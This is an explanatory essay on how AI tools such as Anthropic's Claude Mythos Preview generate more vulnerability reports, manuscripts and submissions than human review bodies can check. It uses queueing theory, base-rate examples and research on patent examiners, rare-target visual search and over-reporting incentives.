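# When AI produces more findings than human reviewers can check

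## What do review bodies do, and when are they overwhelmed?

A review body is an institution or team that must judge what others send it and take responsibility for its decisions. Drug regulators, scientific journals and the maintainers of widely used software are examples. The items they receive, called findings here, include reports, flags, alerts, claimed flaws and manuscripts. Until recently, producing a finding took a person time and skill, which helped keep the number of findings within what reviewers could read. AI systems can now produce findings with very little effort, but checking them still depends largely on people.

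Software security is a clear case. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from late May, gives figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and are largely maintained by volunteers. The model flagged an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real. Yet Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

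Anthropic counted the patches early, given that maintainers conventionally get about 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. But later figures from the security company VulnCheck look no better. Five months into the project, 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed 0.8%.

### The four steps of review

Most review follows the same four steps. At intake, the body receives a finding, records it and checks that it is complete and not a duplicate. At triage, it quickly decides which findings get full review, and in what order. At the judgement step, someone with the right expertise works out whether the finding is correct and how much it matters. The last step is the response, which might be a warning to doctors, a software patch or a letter explaining a rejection.

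In the Glasswing case, reviewers judged each flaw by reproducing it and reassessing its severity. By late May, about 4,450 of the flaws that the model rated as serious had not yet been judged. These were a backlog, meaning findings that a body has received but not yet reviewed. It was mainly the maintainers who responded to the flaws, and they took two weeks on average to patch a serious one.

A more accurate AI tool can leave a review body with more to do. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review of AI output, Naito (2026) argues that greater accuracy tends to reduce the time reviewers spend on judgement, largely because they check less carefully when they seldom find errors. It does not reduce the work of responding, since every finding they accept requires some action. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what happened to the maintainers.

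### Three institutions

Drug-safety agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, watch for harms from medicines already on the market. Manufacturers, doctors and patients send them millions of case reports, each describing a suspected harm to one patient. A single report rarely proves much, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Agency staff therefore search many reports for safety signals, which are information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm, strong enough to investigate. If staff miss a signal, patients keep taking the medicine without knowing the risk.

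The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is built from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records. Each CVE record is public, has its own number and covers one software or hardware vulnerability. Software companies, security researchers and other organisations supply the records. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. NVD analysts add severity scores, affected products and weakness types to the records, which is called enrichment. Security teams elsewhere use these details to decide what to patch first. When the details are missing or late, an organisation may leave a dangerous flaw open because it doesn't know how serious the flaw is.

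In peer review, researchers send manuscripts to a journal or conference, whose editors ask other researchers in the field to assess them. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this work, almost always without pay. One AI conference alone received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting. A flawed paper that gets through can do harm well outside its field. Naito recalls a 2020 paper on the drug hydroxychloroquine that was based on data nobody could verify. The World Health Organization paused part of a large trial because of the paper, which the journal retracted only afterwards.

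In all of these settings, a miss is a real problem that the review body received or should have caught, but did not act on in time. Misses mostly hurt people other than the senders and reviewers, so the reviewers may not learn of them for a long time.

### How AI adds load

A review body's workload is the number of findings it receives in a period multiplied by the average time a reviewer needs to check one. AI can increase both numbers, in three ways that need different remedies.

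One cause of overload is that AI finds more real problems. The investigative newsroom ProPublica viewed a recording of a May 2026 Microsoft meeting at which managers said that Mythos was finding bugs faster than engineers could patch them. In April it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. An engineering manager told staff that the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real". *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post about the volunteer-maintained data-transfer tool curl, describes security reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at or above its 2024 level. Filtering out junk does little to reduce this load, because the findings deserve attention.

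AI also makes false or weak submissions easy to produce. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source data project Apache DataFusion, used to give every proposed code change a proper review because he took the effort of writing one as a sign of commitment to the project. Then the number of open proposals rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) concludes that most new proposals came from short prompts to AI coding tools, with little or no human checking, and that creating one now takes much less effort than reviewing it. Many other institutions relied on the sender's effort in the same way. The computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 examples in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, including grant proposals, patent applications, insurance claims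 and letters to elected officials.

A weak finding can still be true. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, gives the example of a report showing that someone with full administrative control of a machine can misuse a program. This usually matters little, because such a person could do the damage anyway, but each report of this sort may still take hours or days to evaluate.

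Reporting rules can also produce weak findings. US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to a national clearing house. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports, and police could act on none of them because they lacked location or suspect information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, reported that when New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash", a Meta executive blamed federal reporting law for the excess. Whether or not that defence is sound, a sender who must report, and who loses little when a report is useless, has little reason to leave out weak reports.

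The remaining kind of load comes from longer or more polished submissions, which take more time to dismiss because someone has to read each one in full first. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) separates a rise in the number of requests to public services from a rise in the complexity of each. In TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, British public bodies report both at once. Local government lawyers say that complaints that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, and that some reach 200 pages, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

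Polish makes reports slower to review even when it doesn't make them longer. Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that obvious junk is quick to close. The reports that take up reviewers' time are those that look as if they might be real, occupy a skilled person for an hour and turn out to be nothing. Naito suggests that reviewing also takes longer when readers don't know where a statement came from, because they lack a clue to whether it reports a measurement or a guess and must work that out from the words alone. Nobody has measured how much time this uncertainty adds.

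### Precision, misses and base rates

Precision is the share of findings that are real and relevant. It depends equally on how good the tool is and on the base rate, which is the share of real problems among everything the tool examines.

Suppose a tool flags 90% of real problems and only 5% of harmless items. If it checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are real problems, it flags 90 of the real problems and 495 of the 9,900 harmless items. Reviewers therefore receive 585 flags, and about 85% of them are false because harmless items far outnumber real problems.

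Now let the owner of the tool run it on ten times as much material, since doing so costs almost nothing:

| Items scanned | Real problems among them | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100,000, same base rate | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100,000, lower base rate | 200 | 180 | 4,990 | 3% |

If each flag takes an hour to check, the first run creates 585 hours of work and the second creates 5,850, more than three years' work for one person. The last row shows what happens if people scan the most suspicious material first and then move on to less suspicious material. The later scans keep producing false flags but fewer correct ones.

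Improving the tool's accuracy only partly offsets an increase in the number of items. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items instead of 5%, a run of 100,000 items at the original base rate would produce 990 false flags and 900 true ones. Precision would rise to 48%, but the queue would still be more than three times as long as the one the worse tool produced from 10,000 items. Even a tool that never raised a false flag would send reviewers 900 real problems, each needing a response.

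In the first run, the tool failed to flag 10 real problems. If reviewers have time for only half of the 585 flags and take them in order of arrival, they will also leave about 45 real problems unread. Misses then rise from 10 to about 55, even though the tool hasn't changed. Triage is meant to leave fewer real problems unread than reviewing in order of arrival would.

Ellis reports figures from a conference talk on Microsoft's queue for vulnerability reports, where submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist, so 24% of 10,000 reports takes at least 2,400 hours a month, or roughly 15 people working full time. At the old volume of about 1,000 a month and an hour per report, even the 42% rate would have taken only 420 hours.

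### When a body is overwhelmed

Capacity is the reviewer time available in a period at the depth of checking the body requires. A review body is overwhelmed when its load stays above its capacity for a sustained period. Naito writes the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of findings, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is capacity. Because capacity is defined at the required depth, a team that empties its queue by skimming is still overwhelmed, even though it has no backlog.

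A temporary surge differs from a lasting overload because the review body can eventually clear the backlog. For example, a body with 1,000 reviewer hours a month and a usual load of 900 has 100 hours to spare. If the load jumps to 1,500 for one month, those spare hours clear the 500-hour backlog over the next five months. If the load instead settles at 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 hours every month and never clears. A practical test is whether the body's usual spare hours can clear the backlog before the delay does harm, since no fixed number of months separates the two cases.

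Naito names three conditions under which overload tends to persist. First, people remain accountable for errors, so reviewers cannot shift responsibility to the AI. Second, capacity grows slowly because hiring and training take time. Third, anyone may submit findings, so the number submitted is not limited to what reviewers can handle. The third condition does not apply to doctors using AI to help with diagnosis, because the hospital controls their caseload. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and gives no figure for how much overload a particular body can withstand.

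A review body often can't tell at the time whether a surge is a spike or the start of a new level. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. There is some reason to expect reports of software flaws to ease, because old code contains a limited number of flaws. Hendrix and Faler's collection of headlines includes one from November 2026 reporting that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the flood of patches has peaked. There is no such limit on manuscripts and complaints, which people can keep generating for as long as it costs almost nothing to do so.

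## What happens when findings arrive faster than they can be checked?

When a review body's load exceeds its capacity, so that V × L is greater than C, the body must leave some findings for later, spend less time on each one or turn some away. If it leaves them for later, the backlog follows a rule that Naito writes as:

Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + arrivals − capacity)

Q(t) is the reviewer time needed to clear the backlog at the start of period t, and arrivals and capacity are in the same unit. If all findings take equally long to check, the rule also works with a count of findings. For example, a body that receives 110 findings a week and can check 100 adds 520 to its backlog in a year. A backlog can't fall below zero, so reviewers who run out of work can't save the spare hours for a busier week.

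### From backlog to delay

The operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there, or N = λ × T. This is known as Little's law. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because an item accumulates waiting time while it is in a queue. If a queue holds 30 findings on average over ten weeks, those findings accumulate 300 weeks of waiting in total. If 100 findings passed through in that time, each spent three weeks there on average.

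The law holds even when the arrival rate varies, and whatever order findings are checked in. So if all findings take equally long to check, moving urgent ones to the front shortens their wait only by making the others wait longer.

If reviewers check 100 findings a week in order of arrival, a finding that joins a backlog of 520 will wait about 5.2 weeks. The wait stays at 5.2 weeks even if arrivals then fall back to exactly 100 a week, because the reviewers have no spare time to reduce the backlog.

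A short backlog is weak evidence that a reviewing body is keeping up, because some bodies keep their queues short by turning findings away. A queue with a maximum length is always stable, but it loses whatever arrives when it is full (Wu, 2026, *Queuing models*, an MIT lecture). If 110 findings arrive each week and reviewers can check 100, the queue must lose at least ten a week. Journals do something similar when editors desk-reject manuscripts, turning them down without sending them to reviewers. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025) cites earlier research in which editors responded to surges of manuscripts by desk-rejecting more of them.

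### Why delay climbs before capacity is reached

Queues form even when reviewers have enough capacity on average, because findings arrive unevenly. Suppose reviewers can check 100 findings a week, and arrivals alternate between 80 one week and 120 the next. Average arrivals match capacity, but every second week ends with 20 findings unchecked because the spare time from the quiet week can't be carried over.

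The simplest standard model of this is the single-server queue. One reviewer takes findings one at a time, findings arrive at random, and checking times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the reviewer can check μ findings a week on average and λ arrive, the average time a finding spends in the system, including the check itself, is:

T = 1/(μ − λ)

With a capacity of 100 findings and a 40-hour week, the formula gives these results:

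| Arrivals a week | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks (48 minutes) | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (2 hours) | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks (4 hours) | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (8 hours) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week (40 hours) | 99 |
| 110 | Grows without end | Grows without end |

Checking a finding takes 24 minutes on average in every row, so almost all of the delay at 99 arrivals is waiting. A 10% increase in arrivals, from 90 to 99, multiplies the delay by ten because spare capacity falls from ten findings a week to one. These are long-run averages, and at 99 arrivals the queue could take years to reach its average length. Still, an organization that plans to keep its reviewers busy 95% of the time has very little room for extra findings.

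Uneven checking times make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a check begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is load divided by capacity, m is the average checking time, and c² measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). For example, two queues might both average 30 minutes per check. In the first, every report takes exactly 30 minutes. In the second, four reports in five are junk that a reviewer closes in 6 minutes, and the fifth looks plausible and takes 126 minutes. At the same load, findings in the second queue wait more than three times as long.

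For the same reason, a tool that saves time on the average task can still lengthen the queue. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a team takes about an hour to do each task by hand, with little variation. With AI drafts, a person reviews each one in half an hour but misses an error in 15% of them, which creates extra work later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the variation rises sharply. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At nine tasks every ten hours, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the saving in average time matters most when the team is close to capacity.

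### When load compounds and capacity doesn't

So far arrivals have been steady. Naito's main result is that if load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows linearly, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the reviewing body starts with.

Suppose that a body has 100 reviewer hours a week and a load of 50. Its load grows by 30% a year, and each year it hires enough people to add ten hours a week:

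| Year | Load (hours a week) | Capacity (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 65 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 |
| 4 | 143 | 140 |
| 5 | 186 | 150 |

To find the crossing point, let s be the initial ratio of capacity to load, g the annual growth rate of load, and a the capacity added each year as a share of the original. Load equals capacity when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

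t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

In the example, s is 2, g is 0.3 and a is 0.1, so t is about 3.9 years. Load always overtakes capacity eventually, because the logarithm of load rises by the same amount every year, while the logarithm of capacity rises by less and less.

In the formula, initial capacity and hiring appear inside logarithms, so large changes to them gain little time. If a body doubles its capacity once and then holds it fixed, load growing at 30% a year returns it to its original position in ln(2)/ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. After a permanent 95% cut, load has to grow twentyfold to return to its old level, which takes ln(20)/ln(1.3), or about 11.4 years, at the same growth rate. Both delays are somewhat longer if capacity is also growing.

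Faster growth shrinks these gains. If load doubles every year, doubling capacity gains one year and the 95% cut gains about 4.3 years. That rate is plausible, since the number of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, though one year of doubling doesn't establish a trend.

Slowing the growth of the review load does more than adding reviewers. Cutting that growth from 30% to 15% a year multiplies the time before load exceeds capacity by about 1.9, so a body with five years left would have more than nine. If load stops growing, a body that still has spare capacity never runs out. This is why Naito favours limits on what enters review, including a cap and a price for heavy submissions, over measures that only add reviewers.

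The result depends on capacity growing linearly. If capacity compounds too, load overtakes it only if load grows faster. In the example, if load grew at 30% a year and capacity at 20%, load would overtake capacity after about 8.7 years. If both grew at 30%, it never would. Naito considers such matching growth unrealistic for trained human reviewers, because the workforce would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output.

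At least one institution has kept up with a rapid rise in submissions. Gan (2026) examined the records of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in *Execution and Evaluation*. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, about 43% a year. Reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859, about 48% a year, and each paper has had close to four reviews since 2021. Part of the growth in reviews came from a rule, in force since 2025, that every submission must have an author who registers to review.

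The number of reviews is an imperfect measure of capacity because it leaves out how thorough each review is. Gan found that the average review shortened from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, although it was still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their own reviews fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. These declines are modest and have several possible causes, including the new rule itself. The ICLR case shows that review capacity can grow with submissions when the people who submit are also qualified to review. A drug regulator can't recruit reviewers from the patients who send it case reports, so the case provides little evidence about such bodies.

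### Errors that get through

Delay is the visible cost of overload. Naito also gives a formula for the errors that pass review unnoticed:

undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

V is the number of items, p is the probability that an item contains an error, and d is the probability that reviewers detect an error when there is one. The formula fits items that need approval, such as manuscripts and applications. For flags and reports, it gives the number of real ones missed if p is the share that are real and d is the probability that reviewers recognise a real one in time.

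If an agency reviews 1,000 applications a year, 10% of them contain a harmful error, and reviewers detect 80% of those errors, the agency catches 80 and misses 20. If AI then triples the number of applications and halves the error rate, while detection stays at 80%, the agency misses 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 30 errors, or 50% more. The increase is the same whatever the starting figures, because three times the volume at half the error rate always gives one and a half times as many errors. To keep misses constant, the error rate would have to fall to a third of its original level.

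The agency would be unlikely to catch the same share of errors if it had no more reviewer time than before. Suppose it still reviews 1,000 applications properly and approves the other 2,000 unread. It then catches 40 errors, misses ten among the applications it reviewed and lets through 100 among the rest. Misses have risen from 20 to 110, but the number of errors caught has halved, so the agency might conclude from its own records that applications were becoming safer. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Reviewers may also miss more errors in the items they do review if they work faster or less carefully under load.

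It is debatable whether the total number of errors is the right measure. In the case where detection holds, undetected errors rise from 20 in 1,000 applications to 30 in 3,000, but each application is half as likely to contain one. Naito argues for using the absolute number of failures in fields where errors cause severe or irreversible harm. That seems right if every failure harms someone new. But the extra approvals might also bring benefits, such as more useful medicines, which the formula leaves out.

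### Where the argument could fail

Naito tested the model on 100,000 random combinations of assumed values instead of calibrating it. The simulated bodies started with a load between 10% and 50% of capacity and relied only on adding capacity. In the median case, load passed capacity in year five, but this mostly reflects the growth rates chosen. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year and time per item by 10% to 40%, and there is no direct evidence for the time-per-item range. When Naito assumed no growth in time per item, 94.5% of the simulated bodies still ran out of capacity within 30 years.

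The evidence on volume is better but doesn't show steady compound growth. One study that Naito cites found that researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background. This is a one-time increase for each researcher, so total volume rises as adoption spreads. Once most researchers have adopted the tools, volume would keep rising only if the tools improved or people used them more heavily.

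If growth levels off, the timing matters. In the earlier example, a load that stops growing after year three settles at 110 hours, and the body never becomes overloaded. If growth stops after year five, the load settles at 186 hours and hiring doesn't catch up until the middle of year nine. The body is overloaded for nearly five years and still has a backlog to clear afterwards. There is no mathematical reason to expect permanent overload in that case, but five years is a long time to leave security flaws or drug risks unchecked.

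The result also reverses if tools cut the time per item as fast as volume grows. With volume growing at 30% a year, the time per item would have to fall by about 23% a year. A check that takes an hour today would have to be done to the same depth in 16 minutes after five years and in just over four minutes after ten. A tool that halves checking time once doubles capacity, which offsets 2.6 years of growth.

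Any estimate of the time AI saves must also account for later corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing its drafts and fixing the errors that slip past take less human time than doing the tasks by hand, and only if the team uses it for enough of the work. In their example, a team with 10% more work than it can do by hand would have to use AI for at least 61% of its tasks. With 20% more, even using AI for every task wouldn't be enough. They warn that AI can look more helpful than it is when customers or another department deal with the errors, because those hours are missing from the team's records.

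Mechanical checking is a more complete solution. Gan divides checking into a share m that machines can do at any volume and a remainder that needs people, and calculates the share of work that gets checked as m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human load), capped at 100%. If m is 20% and reviewers can cover half of the human load, 60% gets checked. If volume then doubles, the share falls to 40%, but it can never go below 20%. If machines can do all of the checking, everything gets checked at any volume. Naito accepts this and excludes fields where a formal check can establish correctness.

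Institutions don't always use the mechanical checks available to them. Gan estimates that about 52% of ICLR submissions make claims that someone could in principle check by re-running code. But the conference has people read those papers too, so its m is close to zero.

### Data that would calibrate the model

Many institutions already keep some of the records needed to replace these assumptions with measurements. To estimate capacity, Naito suggests plotting each reviewer's workload against later signs of error, such as missed defects and reversed decisions. Capacity is the workload at which errors begin to rise. An institution may never learn of its misses unless outsiders discover them, so to estimate d it would also need to add known errors to the queue from time to time and count how many its reviewers catch.

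Several years of records on the number of findings and the reviewer time spent on each would show whether load is compounding and whether volume or time per item is responsible. Time per item also falls when reviewers start to skim, so it needs to be read alongside the results for the planted errors. If a body introduces an AI tool in some teams before others, comparing those teams would help separate the tool's effect from general growth.

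Bartolucci and Vivo propose linking each correction to the task that caused it, so that rework counts towards the original task. They consider the variability of AI-assisted work the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends on rare, severe failures, and a few months of records may contain none.

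## Do reviewers judge worse under a heavier load?

The formula for undetected errors depends on the chance that reviewers catch an error, which most of the examples so far kept fixed. But reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time for each item. They also seem to miss more when real problems become rare among the items they see, which can happen when AI fills a queue with weak findings.

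### Less time for each item

The clearest field evidence comes from patent examiners, who read an application, search for earlier inventions (prior art) and decide whether the claimed invention is new and not obvious. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied more than a million US applications and about 9,000 examiners in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* An examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on an application.

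Frakes and Wasserman compared each patent examiner with their own earlier record, because hurried and unhurried examiners might differ in skill or handle different kinds of application. They relied on a Patent Office rule that cuts the hours allowed per application by about 10% to 15% with each promotion. For applications in artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner gets the same kind of work but less time to do it. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

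| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | Up 10 to 19 points |
| Share of rejections that cite obviousness | 45% | Down about 5 points |
| Share of prior art in issued patents that the examiner supplied | 55% | Down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | Down 7 points |

Where the table gives a range, the smaller change comes from an estimate that controls for years of experience. Rejecting an application as obvious is especially slow, because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents to show that anyone skilled in the field could have taken the same step. Rejections on other grounds didn't decline in the same way, which suggests that examiners cut back on the work that took longest.

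The comparison with Europe and Japan is a rough test of whether the extra patents were valid, because those two patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among inventions submitted to all three offices, those that US examiners approved at GS-14 were about 16% less likely than those approved at GS-7 to also receive patents from both other offices. This suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average, though it doesn't prove that any particular one was invalid.

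Promotion also brings higher pay, and the last two promotions bring less supervision, so the tighter time limit might not be the cause. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal supervision rules stayed the same, and they didn't keep rising with the pay increases that examiners receive within a grade. They jumped at each promotion and later drifted down. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This pattern fits examiners gradually learning to work within a tighter time limit. For looser supervision to explain it, supervisors would have had to relax their checks at each promotion and then slowly tighten them again.

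Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the US patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Time pressure pushed these errors toward approval because US law requires the office to grant a patent unless the examiner gives grounds for refusing it. An examiner who runs out of time to find such grounds must therefore grant the patent. At other review bodies, rejection may be the easiest decision. A software maintainer who has no time to reproduce a reported flaw might close the report and so miss a real flaw.

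### When real problems become rare

Overload often changes the mix of findings as well as the time available to review them. In the earlier scanning example, precision fell from 15% to 3% when the base rate dropped. Psychologists have studied how such a change affects people by asking them to search for objects in pictures.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed volunteers displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop searching too early.

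Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned that explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, fruit and birds, and to press one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Half could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
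|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. So in most of these cases they had noticed the tool but pressed the "absent" key out of habit before they could stop. A triage system that let reviewers reopen the finding they had just closed might recover some of these misses with very little extra work.

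Hasty key presses are unlikely to fully explain the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether each answer was right. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the delays in the slowing experiment may have been too short, or that people may have used them to put off starting their search.

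*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, suggests that people want much more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though the true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change.

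If people can still tell the difference, they can catch some of what they were missing by accepting weaker evidence, but they will then raise more false alarms, as happened with the bursts of frequent targets. The extra false alarms add to the load of a review body that is already overwhelmed, because each one takes up reviewer time.

Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of problem even when problems in general are common in their queue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A review body could therefore have a good overall detection rate and still miss most cases of an unusual and dangerous type.

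### Supervising a machine that is usually right

An accurate AI tool makes few errors, so the people who check its work are also looking for something rare. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Naito, drawing on earlier research, identifies trust in AI as a major cause and notes that explaining the output to reviewers has often failed to help.

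When a machine is usually wrong, reviewers may start to dismiss its correct findings too. Doctors who see many irrelevant drug-interaction warnings from prescribing software may begin to dismiss warnings unread, which researchers call alert fatigue. The share of warnings that doctors override is a poor measure of this problem, because overriding an irrelevant warning is the right decision. A more informative study would have independent experts identify the warnings that mattered, then test whether doctors override more of those when they receive more warnings in total.

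Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that paying supervisors to stay vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. For example, suppose that checking an output carefully takes effort the supervisor values at $1 and catches any error, and that the employer can see only whether the final result was right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, careful checking raises the supervisor's chance of earning a bonus for a right result from 90% to 100%. The bonus must be at least $10 for that 10-point increase to be worth $1 of effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100, and the employer pays it for almost every output even though there are fewer errors to catch.

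The cost in this example depends on what the employer can observe. If the employer could pay for each error caught, the reward per error would still have to rise from $10 to $100, but the supervisor would earn it a tenth as often, so the average cost would stay at $1 per output. The employer would need a reliable way to confirm that the errors were real, or supervisors would have a reason to invent them.

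### When senders report everything

Reviewers' judgement also depends on how selective the senders are. Since 1996, US banks have had to send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction appears to involve money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this system in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). The government fines a bank for not reporting a transaction that later proves to be laundering, but there is no penalty for reporting a harmless one.

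Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of the laundering transfers and 90% of the legitimate ones. The monitoring will flag 1,080 transfers as suspicious, of which 90 (8.3%) are laundering. Of the 8,920 it doesn't flag, 10 (0.11%) are laundering. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, the reports are very useful, because a reported transfer is about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one.

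For each innocent-looking transfer, the bank compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it can expect if it doesn't. In Takáts's model it files when:

cost of filing < chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine

Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time and the government discovers 5% of unreported laundering. With a fine of $1 million, the expected fine for not reporting an innocent-looking transfer is about $56, so the bank doesn't file. With a fine of $25 million, the amount Riggs Bank paid for failing to file reports, the expected fine is about $1,400, so the bank files. The same reasoning applies to every other innocent-looking transfer, so the bank reports all 10,000 transfers. A reported transfer is now laundering 1% of the time, the same rate as among all transfers, so the reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

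In Takáts's model, raising fines from zero at first increases the number of successful prosecutions, because banks need some reason to monitor their customers. Beyond a certain point, higher fines push prosecutions back down to where they would be with no reports at all, while banks still bear the cost of filing. Takáts recommends lower fines and possibly a fee for each report. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, which already raises a bank's chance of being caught.

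The result depends on the assumption that a report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank was. If banks could attach an honest estimate of their suspicion, investigators could start with the most suspicious transfers even if banks reported everything. But banks might not give honest estimates, since a low estimate could look bad if the transfer turned out to be criminal.

Takáts points out that US fines and reports both rose in the decade before his paper, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. Evidence from Italy is less favourable. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied how banks' reporting changed after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality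 ones. This shows that tougher oversight need not flood investigators with useless reports, but it doesn't refute the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting.

It is hard to tell whether the United States has passed that point. Banks and other businesses filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, or about 11,000 a day, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting rules, notes that only 11.7% of criminal investigations by the US tax agency began with such a report. Yet Bramwell's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (2026) reports that the agency's investigators used bank filings of some kind in nearly every case. Both can be true, because investigators may search the filings after another lead has started a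 case.

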